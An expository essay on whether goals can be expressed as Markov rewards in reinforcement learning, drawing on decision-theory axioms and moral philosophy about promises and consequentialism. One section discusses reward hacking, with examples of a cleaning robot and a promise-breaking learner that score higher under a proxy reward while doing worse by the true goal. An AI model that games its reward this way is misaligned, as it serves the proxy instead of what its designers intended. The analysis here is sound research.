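When a reward exists, the one the program finds can also be good for learning. Abel and colleagues tested this in a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the robot slipped sideways 35 percent of the time. Alice accepted two very cautious policies. With the computed reward, a standard learning algorithm soon found one of them, whereas the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour. The comparison favoured the computed reward, because Alice had to know the right policies to compute it.

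### One task in two buildings

A reward that works in one environment may fail in another. For example, two buildings each have a lift that serves two floors and has two levers. In the first building, lever 1 keeps the lift where it is and lever 2 sends it to the other floor. In the second, the levers are swapped. The task is to pull lever 1 on the lower floor and lever 2 on the upper floor.

In the first building, someone who does this ends up staying on the lower floor, so a reward for being on the lower floor expresses the task. In the second building, someone following the same policy ends up staying on the upper floor, so the reward must favour the upper floor. No reward for being on a particular floor works in both. Abel and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that a task may be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all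 of them. If a common reward exists, Alice can find it by putting the constraints from all the environments into one linear program.

Their proof covers only rewards that depend on the state. If the reward may also depend on the action, Alice can give a reward of 1 for the right lever on each floor, which works in both buildings. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for rewards that depend on actions, but they did not prove it.

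### Several objectives

Visit counts also show what a second reward can add. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. A threshold on the policy's return then divides the space in two with a flat surface. Ann's four diets are the corners of a parallelogram, with the varied ones at opposite corners, so no straight cut separates the varied diets from the other two.

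Limits on two rewards can separate the varied diets from the monotonous ones. Miura uses one reward that gives 1 for the second action and another that gives −1 for it, and calls a policy acceptable if the first return is at least 2 and the second at least −8. Ann's diet is therefore acceptable if it includes between 2 and 8 discounted servings of meat. The varied diets provide 5.26 and 4.74, while the monotonous ones provide 0 and 10. Miura proves that limits on several rewards can separate any set of good deterministic policies from the bad ones, if no good policy has the same visit counts as a bad one. This requires at most as many rewards as there are bad policies.

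Suppose a rule ranks policies by their expected returns on several rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a single Markov reward can produce the same ranking only if a weighted sum of the original rewards also produces it.

A father helps one of his two daughters with her homework each evening, and he wants the daughter who gets less help to get as much as possible. With γ = 0.9, always helping the elder gives the daughters expected discounted totals of 10 and 0, always helping the younger gives 0 and 10, and tossing a coin gives 5 and 5, so he prefers the coin. If a single Markov reward gives *e* for helping the elder and *y* for helping the younger, the three policies are worth 10*e*, 10*y* and 5*e* + 5*y*. The last value is the average of the other two, so no choice of *e* and *y* makes the coin better than both other policies.

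Other rules fail for similar reasons, except in trivial cases:

- putting the objectives in strict order of priority, so that the second matters only to break ties in the first
- counting how many objectives reach a target
- maximising one objective while keeping another above a minimum, such as delivering parcels quickly with few accidents.

Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to one by the economist John Harsanyi. He showed in 1955 that, under certain conditions, a group's preferences must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

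Some researchers therefore keep the rewards separate. *LEMUR* (2026), for example, describes a system that learns a different reward model from each stream of human feedback and trains a set of policies on all of them together. Bowling and colleagues point out that goals with minimum requirements can violate the standard axioms of rational choice, so a defender of the reward hypothesis could say that such goals are irrational, though this is harder to say about the father, who seems reasonable.

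### Caution about risk

Suppose one policy always earns 5, while another earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble has the higher expected return, 5.5, but a cautious person may prefer the certain 5. Economists usually model such caution by applying a function to the return that flattens as the return grows, such as the square root. The certain 5 is then worth about 2.24, and the gamble is worth about 1.66 on average.

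It would be convenient if Alice could change the rewards so that each history's return became the square root of what it was. Skalse and Abate prove that she can't, as long as the discount factor is at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank all possible histories in the same order, their returns must satisfy

G₁ = b·G₂ + a

for some fixed *a* and some positive *b*. Alice can stretch or shift the returns, but not bend them.

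The condition on the discount factor ensures there are no gaps between possible returns. Suppose each step yields either 0 or 1. With γ = 0.5, the steps have weights 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and by choosing which steps yield 1 we can produce any total from 0 to 2, as with binary digits. With γ = 0.4, the steps after the first add up to at most 0.67, so no history has a return between 0.67 and 1. When there are no gaps, many different histories have equal returns, and these ties fix how much each step is worth relative to the others. Skalse and Abate don't know whether the theorem fails below 0.5, but practitioners rarely use such low values.

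The right amount of caution also depends on past winnings. If utility is the square root of total winnings, someone with nothing should take a certain 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing. Someone who already has 100 should take the gamble, since the average of √111 and √100 is about 10.27 and √105 is about 10.25. A Markov reward can't reproduce this unless the state records the winnings so far.

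Tree-shaped environments are an exception. Only one path leads to each state, so the state identifies the whole history, and Alice can transform the returns however she likes. But she would need to know the environment in detail, and the rewards would no longer work if the environment changed.

### What the agent could do

Some instructions concern what is possible as well as what happens. "Always be able to return to the start" requires the agent to keep a way back, but not to use it. Skalse and Abate call such tasks *modal*, after the philosophical term for facts about what could or must be the case. They represent a modal task with a reward that depends on the state, the action and the environment's transition probabilities, which determine what the agent could do next.

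A cleaning robot must always be able to return to its charger. In one house, the cellar door opens from both sides. In another, it locks behind anyone who goes through. Entering the cellar is fine in the first house and a mistake in the second, although the state and action are the same. A Markov reward can give the right ranking in either house, but no single Markov reward does so in both. Skalse and Abate prove that the same is true of every modal task, except those that don't really depend on the transitions.

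To write a reward for each house, Alice would have to work out in advance every state from which the robot couldn't get back, and people use reinforcement learning largely because they don't know the environment that well. Modal instructions can also be safer. If engineers train a robot in a simulation that understates the risk of accidents, telling it to avoid states that could quickly lead to an accident is better than telling it only to avoid accidents.

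Skalse and Abate sketch an algorithm for such tasks. While the robot learns to clean, it also learns how well it could return to the charger from each state, and the reward for cleaning shrinks towards zero in states from which it could not return. They had not implemented the algorithm.

Ann's promise also has a modal side. If she lends Ben's book to a cousin who is about to emigrate, she has done something wrong even before the book is due back, because she probably can no longer keep her promise.

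### Isn't one good policy enough?

Alice has a simple reply to most of this. Any deterministic, state-based policy is optimal in any environment if the reward is 0 for the action it takes in each state and −1 for every other action. If the doctor approves of fish at home and meat at the office, Alice can reward exactly that and ignore the other varied diet. Skalse and Abate accept this, and say the problem would be rather trivial if expressing a task only meant making one such policy optimal.

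Skalse and Abate show that a Markov reward can make a set of policies exactly the optimal ones only if the set consists of all the policies that choose from some list of permitted actions in each state. For example, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would also be optimal.

The more important difficulty is that learning algorithms rarely find the optimal policy in a complicated environment, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that cleans houses. Suppose that cleaning the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3, but the robot gets a reward of 1 for each room. Cleaning all three rooms is the best policy under both sets of numbers. But a robot that cleans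 only the attic and bedroom gets a reward of 2, while one that cleans only the kitchen gets 1, even though the kitchen is worth 3 and the other two rooms together are worth 2.5.

The same thing happens to Ann if we use Alice's recipe to make "promise, then hand over" optimal. With γ = 0.9, the returns are:

| How Ann gets the book | What she does | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | hands it over | 0 |
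| Promise | keeps it | −0.9 |
| Gift | hands it over | −1 |
| Gift | keeps it | −1.9 |

If Ann accepts gifts and keeps them, she does nothing wrong, but she earns the least reward of all. She can earn more by promising to return the book and then keeping the book. If she learns by small changes, she may well start breaking promises before she learns to keep them, and she will go on breaking them if she stops learning too early.

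Skalse, Howe and colleagues call two rewards *hackable* if some change of policy raises the expected return on one and lowers it on the other. They found that, across all state-based policies, including those that choose at random, two rewards avoid this only if they rank every policy identically or one of them treats all policies as equal. For a finite set of policies, however, they proved that one can always find a different reward that is not hackable with the first. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that their theorem needs, which is that the visit counts of the policies must not all lie on one line. Hackability means that a harmful change of policy exists, but an agent may not make it, so many imperfect rewards may still work well in practice.

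Alice's reply also assumes that some state-based policy is good enough. No such policy exists if Ben decides whether the book is a loan or a gift and the state still records only where the book is.

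## What must preferences be like for a Markov reward to fit them?

The borrowed book and the varied diet are single cases in which no Markov reward works. A more general approach is to work out which conditions preferences must meet for a fitting Markov reward to exist. Researchers have found a complete list of five. Ann's preferences about the book can satisfy the first four, which are the standard axioms of rational choice, but they violate the fifth.

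### A utility for every history

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern stated the first four axioms in the 1940s. They concern *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to outcomes. Here the outcomes are whole histories, so one lottery might be an even chance of "promise, then hand over" and "gift, then keep". For any lotteries A, B and C:

- *Completeness*: A is at least as good as B, or B is at least as good as A, or both.
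- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: if A is at least as good as B, it stays so when we mix each of them with C in the same proportions.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when each outcome can be given a number, its *utility*, so that the better lottery is always the one with the higher average utility. The best history can be given utility 1 and the worst 0. The utility of any other history is then the probability *p* at which the person is indifferent between that history and a gamble that gives the best with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. Ann might give 1 to returning the borrowed book, 1 to keeping the gift, 0.6 to returning the gift and 0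 to keeping the borrowed book.

These numbers match the ordinary judgement, but they are utilities for histories, not rewards for steps. The four axioms do not relate the utility of one history to that of another, even if the two differ only in the last step, so Ann would need a separate number for every possible history. Bowling and colleagues noted that we can still define each reward as a change in utility, but that reward may depend on everything that came before.

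### Memorylessness

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, supplied a condition that links the utilities. Under *memorylessness*, the past never changes which of two futures is preferred. If a history *τ* ends in some state, and L and M are lotteries over what could follow from that state, then

(τ then L) is at least as good as (τ then M) if and only if L is at least as good as M.

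They proved that preferences satisfy this and the four standard axioms exactly when the utility of a history has the form

u(t then h) = r(t) + m(t)·u(h)

Here *t* is the first step, *h* is the rest of the history, m(t) is a positive number, and a history with no steps has a utility of zero.

The proof compares two utility functions for futures, one with the same step *t* put in front of every future and one without. By memorylessness, both rank all lotteries over futures alike. Utilities that rank all lotteries alike can differ only in their zero point and unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. So *t* can only stretch or shrink the utility of a future by some factor m(t) and then shift it by some amount r(t). Utility can therefore be specified with two numbers for each step instead of one for each history.

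The factor m(t) acts like a discount factor that varies from step to step and can exceed 1. To get a plain sum of rewards, with m(t) always 1, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh needed a stronger axiom, *additivity*. Under memorylessness, the past can't change which of two futures is better, and under additivity it also can't change how much better. Ordinary discounting is compatible with additivity if we treat it as a chance that the process ends. For example, a discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to a 10 percent chance of stopping after each step.

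### Temporal γ-indifference

Bowling and colleagues put the discount into the axiom itself. Under *temporal γ-indifference*, each step *t* has a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B,

1/(1 + γ(t)) · (t then A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) · (t then B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · A

The fractions are probabilities, and "~" means that the person is indifferent. Going through *t* first multiplies the difference in value between A and B by γ(t), whatever A and B are. If γ(t) is 1, both gambles are even, and the person doesn't mind which of the two futures comes after *t*.

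Suppose *t* is an hour in a queue, with a reward of −1 and a discount of 0.5. A fine dinner is worth 10 and a plain one 4. Queueing first reduces these values to 4 and 1, and the difference between them from 6 to 3. The first gamble gives a two-thirds chance of queueing for the fine dinner and otherwise the plain dinner at once, which is worth ⅔ × 4 + ⅓ × 4 = 4. The second gives a two-thirds chance of queueing for the plain dinner and otherwise the fine dinner at once, which is worth ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 10 = 4.

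Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward *r* and discounts γ(t) with

u(t then h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

They also gave an efficient way to find the numbers by comparing a single step with the same step taken twice. For example, if one good day is worth 2 and two in a row are worth 3, the discount after a good day must be 0.5, because 3 = 2 + 0.5 × 2.

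Their axiom amounts to memorylessness if the discount γ(t) may be any positive number, and to additivity if it is always 1. A discount of 0 means nothing afterwards matters, as when a game ends. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, reworded memorylessness to allow for such final events.

### Why a fixed discount is not enough

Before either of these theorems, Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, used rational choice to defend a discount that varies from step to step. Pitis added three axioms to the standard four and assumed that preferences don't depend on the history. The most important addition is *dynamic consistency*, which means that acting today doesn't change which plan the agent prefers for tomorrow. Pitis ranked policies from a given state rather than histories, because it is unclear whether to judge a history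 by what happened or by what could have happened. The same question determines whether we judge the two drivers differently in cases of moral luck.

Pitis's example is a walk along an endless cliff with three parallel paths, where the walker can jump down to a lower path but can't climb back. Staying on the low path for ever is worth 100, on the middle path 0, and on the high path 50. From the middle path, jumping down at once is worth 80, and waiting one step first is worth 70. With a fixed discount of 0.9, a step along the middle path must therefore have a reward of 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, so staying there for ever is worth −20. From the high path, starting down at once is worth 70, and waiting one step first is worth 60. The same calculation gives a reward of −3 for a step along the high path, so staying there for ever is worth −30. These rewards make the high path worth 10 less than the middle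 path, although it should be worth 50 more.

If the discount can vary, a Markov reward can fit the numbers. Each step on the middle path has a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875, and each step on the high path has a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5. Waiting on the high path is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60, and staying there forever is worth 50.

Economists had derived similar formulas in the 1970s and 1980s, but with discounts that never exceed 1. Their argument assumes that people have preferences about every sequence of steps, including one step repeated forever. Pitis objected that many such sequences are impossible, since a chess player can't make the same opening move repeatedly. Pitis therefore allowed discounts above 1, as long as the distant future eventually counts for little. Pitis also proved that a fixed discount is always enough to rank the best policy first and give it its correct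 value, though worse policies may then be ranked in the wrong order, as with Alice's recipe.

### Testing values against the axioms

Ann's preferences in the borrowed-book example violate memorylessness, because a past event reverses her preference between the same two futures. No choice of discounts helps, because a positive discount can't change which future is better, and a discount of 0 would make her indifferent, which is also wrong.

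The varied diet fails in the same way, since eating fish yesterday makes meat better today, and vice versa. Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to their fifth axiom. The requirement that the robot always move in the same direction also conflicts with their assumption that policies which produce the same histories are equally good.

A preference for things that get better is a less clear case. Let a low day have a reward r(low) and a high day a reward r(high), and suppose that someone prefers low-then-high to high-then-low. With a constant discount γ below 1, this requires

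r(low) + γ·r(high) > r(high) + γ·r(low)

Collecting terms gives (1 − γ)·r(low) > (1 − γ)·r(high), so r(low) > r(high). A person who maximized this reward over a single day would therefore wrongly choose the low day.

A discount that depends on the step avoids this. Let the rewards be 1 and 2, with a discount of 1 after a low day and 0.5 after a high day:

| Days | Calculation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
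| low, high | 1 + 1 × 2 | 3 |
| high, low | 2 + 0.5 × 1 | 2.5 |
| high alone | 2 | 2 |
| low alone | 1 | 1 |

The same numbers fit the diners who wanted the French dinner sooner when it was the only one, but last when they also had a Greek dinner to schedule. No fixed set of weights could fit both preferences. Suppose the French dinner is the high day, the Greek dinner is the low day, and an ordinary month has a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.9. The French dinner alone is then worth 2 if it comes first and 1.8 if it comes a month later.

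But the solution has an odd consequence. Three high days are worth 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5, while a low day followed by two high days is worth 1 + 3 = 4. Someone with these preferences would give up a good first day for a worse one, and different numbers don't avoid the problem. Low-then-high beats high-then-low exactly when

r(low)·(1 − γ(high)) > r(high)·(1 − γ(low))

An endless run of high days is worth r(high)/(1 − γ(high)). Replacing its first day with a low one raises that value exactly when a low day followed by a high one is worth more than the reverse. So if the rewards are positive and the discounts are at most 1, any Markov reward that favours improvement in pairs of days also favours replacing the first day of a long enough run of high days with a low one. Some people might accept this because they think hardship makes later pleasures sweeter, but a person can like improvement without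 accepting it.

Varying discounts also can't explain why the museum visitors moved the French dinner from the third Saturday to the first once a lobster dinner was fixed for the fifth. The value of the lobster dinner is multiplied by the discounts of the four evenings before it. Both plans contain the same four evenings in a different order, so the lobster dinner adds the same amount to each plan's total and can't reverse the choice.

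Violations that depend on accumulated amounts are easier to repair. Someone who wants exactly three apples prefers another apple after two but not after three, which violates memorylessness if the state doesn't record the count. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) extends the result of Bowling and colleagues to agents that keep track of a running total. Without discounting, each apple up to the third then has a reward of 1, and each later one has a reward of −1. But the method works only for goals that score each final total and average the scores. Adding memory to the state can repair a failure of the fifth axiom but not a failure of independence, because independence concerns lotteries over whole histories, however we define the state.

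Strict priorities violate continuity. For example, someone might refuse any increase in the risk of a death, however much convenience it would bring. Shakerinava and colleagues show that representing such preferences requires a ranked list of rewards instead of a single number.

### Should goals satisfy the axioms?

Bowling and colleagues show what someone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to assume, without claiming to confirm or refute it. Psychologists have found that people violate the standard axioms in many ways, but Bowling and colleagues reply that how people behave is different from how they would express their goals. Their theorem covers goals that can be expressed rationally. A sceptic can reply that this makes the hypothesis easier to defend by narrowing what counts as a goal.

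David Abel, who worked on that theorem, returned to its axioms in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. There, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that anyone who writes down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, and should ask whether that is appropriate. Their main example is completeness. The philosopher Ruth Chang has discussed whether we can compare values such as justice and mercy, and it is hard to say what common measure would apply to a walk on the beach and a breakfast. The husband in Raz's example refuses to compare his wife's company with money, so his preferences also violate completeness. A numerical reward can't represent his refusal, because any two numbers can be compared.

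They also mention the economist Maurice Allais's paradox about independence. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. The two choices differ only in the remaining 89 percent of cases, in which both options pay $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Under independence, this shared part should not affect which option people prefer. Defenders of the axiom can reply that people who lose the first gamble also regret turning down a certain million. If the history includes that regret, the two choices need not conflict.

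Goals with limits can violate independence. Suppose a delivery firm wants to deliver as many parcels as possible while keeping the chance of an accident at or below 2 percent. Fast driving delivers 10 parcels with a 4 percent chance of an accident, and careful driving delivers 6 with a 1 percent chance, so the firm prefers careful driving. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the van goes out. Fast driving then delivers 5 parcels on average with a 2 percent chance of an accident, and careful driving delivers 3 with a 0.5 percent chance, so the firm now prefers fast driving.

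Bowling and colleagues think this is a reason to distrust such goals. Under such a goal, once the coin has sent the van out, the driver should drive fast only because the van might have stayed in the garage. They find it hard to believe that the best way to continue depends on alternatives that never happened. Whether an agent should still stick to the plan that was best before the toss is a separate dispute about rational planning.

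Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that living things do not fit the axioms. They accept the reward hypothesis on its own terms but think it leaves out another kind of goal-directed behaviour. They first argue that evolution fills different niches with organisms, such as grass and grasshoppers, that nobody can rank on a single scale, so completeness fails for the ultimate goal of survival and reproduction. But this shows only that species have no common ranking, since a single grasshopper could still have complete preferences about its own future.

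Hamidi and Deacon's second argument is that an animal's everyday goals mostly involve limits, such as gathering food while keeping the risk of death below a set level, and so violate independence as the delivery firm's goal does. This is true if the limit applies to an average risk. But an animal dies when its actual temperature reaches a lethal level, and a reward that penalises reaching that level satisfies all the axioms. Their argument is stronger when an animal's best strategy is to forage at random half the time, because an agent that maximises a single reward never needs to choose at random.

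These arguments mostly concern the four standard axioms, but promises and gifts violate the fifth, memorylessness. It is also the hardest to defend as a requirement of reason, since nobody would call Ann irrational for returning a loan and keeping a gift. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh justify memorylessness by analogy, suggesting that if the present state is enough to predict the future, it should also be enough to compare futures. The borrowed book shows that this doesn't follow. Pitis argues more modestly that many learning programs choose actions from the current state alone, so their preferences can't depend on anything else.

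Abel and Ho compare the axioms with the rules of logic, some of which logicians have rejected to study other systems. They think that choosing axioms is part of deciding what a goal means, and that which axioms goals need is still an open question. Whether preferences satisfy memorylessness can also depend on what the state records. Pitis describes a construction that treats two histories as the same state only if they end in the same place and lead to the same preferences between all later policies. Ann's two ways of getting the book then lead to different states, so her preferences are memoryless again.

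## Can history simply be added to the state?

A defender of Markov rewards can say that the borrowed-book example shows only that the state was badly chosen. A physicist who records a ball's position but not its velocity can't predict where it will go next, but adding the velocity fixes this without recording the ball's whole history. Likewise, once the modeller adds Ann's promise to the state, a Markov reward will rank her options correctly. If this always works, the theorems about what Markov rewards can't express are warnings to modellers, and we learn little about values from them.

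The defender is right that history can, in principle, be added to the state. The difficulties are how much the state would have to contain and who decides what belongs in it.

### Rewarding each change in utility

Bowling and colleagues show that the remedy works for any preferences that satisfy the four standard axioms. Those axioms guarantee a utility u(h) for every history *h*, including unfinished ones. The reward for a step *t* is then the change in utility that it brings:

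r(t; h) = u(h then t) − u(h)

If a history with no steps has a utility of 0, the rewards along a three-step history add up to

u(t₁) + [u(t₁t₂) − u(t₁)] + [u(t₁t₂t₃) − u(t₁t₂)] = u(t₁t₂t₃)

because each intermediate utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

Ann's utilities for the four complete histories are the totals in the last column below. Suppose that having just made the promise has a utility of 0.5, and having just accepted the gift 0.8. The rewards are then:

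| History | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise, then hands it over | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Promise, then keeps it | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Gift, then hands it over | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Gift, then keeps it | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

Handing over the book has a reward of 0.5 after the promise and −0.2 after the gift, so the reward can't depend only on where the book is. The intermediate utilities of 0.5 and 0.8 could be any numbers, since they cancel when the rewards are summed. With discounting, we have to divide each reward by its discount weight, so for γ = 0.9 the reward for handing over the book after the promise becomes about 0.56.

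The construction requires someone to have already assigned a utility to every history, so it doesn't help anyone find out what is valuable. It calculates rewards from those utilities, much as one could calculate someone's monthly savings from her bank balances.

### What a full history costs

Suppose a model has ten states and four actions, so each step has 40 possible state-action pairs. After ten steps there are 40¹⁰ possible histories, or about 10 quadrillion. Looking up a million of them every second would take more than 300 years. If the state records only the present situation and the number of steps so far, there are 110 possibilities.

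Learning is even harder than storage. An agent learns the value of an action by trying it repeatedly in the same state, but if the state is the whole history, the agent will hardly ever be in the same state twice. The agent would need some way to tell which histories are alike, and the full record doesn't provide one.

The agent may also never have seen the part of the history that matters. Suppose Ann asks a household robot to deal with Ben, but she bought the robot after she got the book. Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025) point out in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* that if an agent can't observe the record its reward depends on, the problem becomes *partially observable*, so the agent has to act on a guess about the state. If the robot thinks the book is a loan with probability *p*, Ann's utilities give an expected value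 of p + 0.6(1 − p) for handing it over and 1 − p for keeping it. The robot should therefore hand it over whenever *p* is above 2/7, or about 29 percent. This policy is sensible, but it will sometimes return a gift, however carefully the designer has defined the state.

### Keeping only what matters

Most values need only a record shorter than the full history. Such a record is enough if the agent can update it from the previous record and the latest step, and if the record and the latest step together determine the reward. For example, a chess player may not castle once the king has moved, so chess programs store a few yes-or-no flags beside the position of the pieces. Ann needs one flag, which she sets when she makes the promise and clears when she returns the book.

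For the peak-end rule, the record is the worst pain so far and the latest pain. If ratings are whole numbers from 0 to 10, the record has only 66 possible values, while twenty minutes of ratings can produce more than 10²⁰ different histories.

Adding the running total of reward to the state is enough for targets and for limits on risk. In *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) want a program to copy an expert's attitude to risk as well as the expert's average result, so it has to match the whole distribution of returns, including how often the result is bad. They prove that a policy based only on the state and the step number can miss this distribution by a wide margin, even in a three-step task. A policy that also uses the reward gathered so far can match it exactly, however the expert uses the past. At each state, step and total, this policy chooses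 each action as often as the expert does there on average.

In the worst case every history has a different total, and the record is as large as the full history. Lazzati and Metelli avoid this by rounding each reward to a multiple of some small number θ. For eleven steps with rewards between 0 and 1, a θ of 0.01 leaves at most 1,101 totals. Without rounding, the model with ten states and four actions could have 40¹⁰ totals in the worst case. Rounding may put the copied distribution off by up to 0.11, measured as the average distance the returns would have to move to match the original distribution.

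Even short records can make the state very large when combined. Thirty borrowed books need thirty flags, which have more than a billion combined settings. A simple learner also treats every pairing of state and record as new, so it has to relearn how the world works for each one. In a grid of 225 cells with four actions and a record with ten values, an agent that must try each action 100 times in each pairing needs 900,000 trials.

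Trapasso and colleagues avoid most of this repetition by using the fact that the record affects the reward but not where a move leads. The agent can learn where each of the 900 pairs of cell and action leads just once, in 90,000 trials. If the record changes in a fixed way, one observation is then enough for each of the 2,250 pairs of cell and record value. In their experiments, the agent needed between a tenth and a hundredth as much experience as several standard methods. The same separation helps Ann, since handing someone a book works the same way whether or not she promised to.

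The hardest part is deciding what to record. One flag stops being enough if Ben tells Ann to keep the book, or if it turns out that he got the promise by threatening her or had stolen the book himself. A full history would cover all these cases but is too large to use, while a short record covers only the cases the modeller foresaw.

### The same move in ethics

Moral philosophers have had a similar argument about consequentialism. If someone objects that Ann should keep her promise even when breaking it would do a little more good, a consequentialist can answer that the broken promise should itself be counted among the results. James Dreier's recipe, which Brown (2011) quotes in *Consequentialize This*, is to count whatever features of an act a moral theory treats as relevant among the act's consequences. A theory that forbids breaking promises becomes one on which a broken promise is a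 bad consequence. Philosophers call this *consequentialising* a theory.

The recipe needs a broad idea of an outcome. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains, it is now standard for an act's outcome to include everything that would be true if the agent performed it, including the act itself. Amartya Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) similarly argues that preferences may depend on the process of choice, including who chooses. A guest at a garden party may be delighted if the host leads him to the most comfortable chair but unwilling to hurry over and take it, though he would end up in the same chair either way. Sen distinguishes the *culmination outcome*, here who ends up in which chair, from the *comprehensive outcome*, which also includes how they got there.

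Even a broad idea of outcomes is not enough to represent constraints. Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. If each broken promise counts as −1, Abe should break his, since −1 is better than −2. Consequentialisers therefore usually let each person rank outcomes differently. If Abe counts his own broken promise as −3 and other people's as −1, he should keep his promise. But he should break it if that would stop four other people from breaking theirs, and any finite penalty has such a limit. Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, describes how an absolute ban on lying becomes an infinite disvalue that each person attaches to her own lies. An infinite penalty for broken promises has the same problem as an infinitely important sacred value. It implies that Ann should never borrow a book, because there is always some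 chance that she will fail to return it.

Philosophers consequentialise for different reasons. Douglas Portmore thinks what is right depends on which outcomes the agent ought to prefer, and wants a theory that keeps this idea without approving of broken promises. Dreier thinks the original theory and the recast one are the same view in two notations, like a temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Seth Lazar does it for convenience, so he can use decision theory to work out what duties require when the facts are uncertain. Lazar's reason is closest to that of an engineer who adds a flag for promises to the state because standard learning algorithms need a Markov reward.

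The most serious complaint is that the recast theory gets the explanation backwards. Ross and E. F. Carritt both argued that if broken promises are bad, they are bad because breaking a promise is wrong. The Encyclopedia describes a general procedure that ranks the outcome of every permissible act above those of the forbidden alternatives. The ranking always agrees with the original theory because it is copied from the theory's verdicts. The change-in-utility reward is copied in the same way, since Ann's reward for returning the loan is higher only because someone has already decided that promises are binding. This counts against anyone who thinks the reward explains why Ann should return the book, but not against Lazar or the engineer, who want a usable summary of the verdicts.

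### What resists redescription

Brown asks whether every moral theory can take this form. To make the consequentialiser's job easy, he lets "the good" mean whatever ought to be maximised. This seems to make consequentialism true by definition, but Brown compares it to phlogiston, the name that chemists once gave to the substance released in burning. The definition didn't guarantee that there was such a substance, and there may likewise be nothing that a given moral theory tells everyone to maximise. He proves that a theory's verdicts fit exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds if and only if they meet three conditions:

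- *Agent neutrality*: the same options are right whoever has to choose between them.
- *No moral dilemmas*: at least one option is always right.
- *Dominance*: if *x* is right and *y* is wrong when both are available, *y* is never right when *x* is available.

Side constraints violate agent neutrality. If only Ann violates a right in one world and only Ben does in another, each of them should choose the world in which the other does it. Reinforcement learning can allow for this by giving Ann and Ben different rewards. Brown considers letting the ranking of outcomes vary from person to person, but objects that many such rankings would then fit the same verdicts, because nobody has to compare an outcome for Ann with an outcome for Ben. His objection matters less for rewards, which are never unique anyway, since doubling every reward changes no choice.

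A theory that requires only good-enough results can violate dominance. Suppose an act is right if it produces at least 80 percent of the well-being that the best available act would. If the options produce 100, 80 and 120, the minimum is 96, so the 100 is right and the 80 is wrong. If we replace the 120 with 60, the minimum falls to 80, so the 100 and the 80 are both right. A Markov reward can reproduce these verdicts because a different set of options means a different state, and the reward for choosing the 80 can differ between the two states.

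Dilemmas are harder to accommodate. Suppose Ann has promised to meet Ben in one town and her sister in another, both at noon, and breaking a promise is always wrong. A reward can penalise both choices, and can make her worse off than if she had made only one promise. But when there are finitely many actions, at least one has the highest expected return, so no reward makes every action wrong, however much history the state contains. Brown thinks dilemmas are implausible, and welcomes the limits on consequentialising because they show that consequentialism isn't empty.

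### When redescription explains everything

John Broome raised a similar worry about rational choice. In his example, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences violate transitivity, but Maurice has a reason for them. Cities bore him and mountains frighten him, but staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would be cowardly. If we treat "at home" and "at home as a coward" as different outcomes, his preferences form a consistent ranking, with the cowardly version last.

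Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, shows how easily this can be overused. Herb wants only a high return on his shares. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates buying certain shares when certain others are on offer. We can make his preferences transitive too, by treating "Fiat instead of Renault" and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" as different outcomes. The same method can remove any cycle of preferences, so if we may always use it, nobody can violate transitivity.

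Memorylessness can become an empty requirement in the same way. Pitis's construction splits the state wherever preferences differ. This makes Ann's preferences satisfy the axiom, but it would do the same for someone who returned borrowed books only if the books had come in a blue bag.

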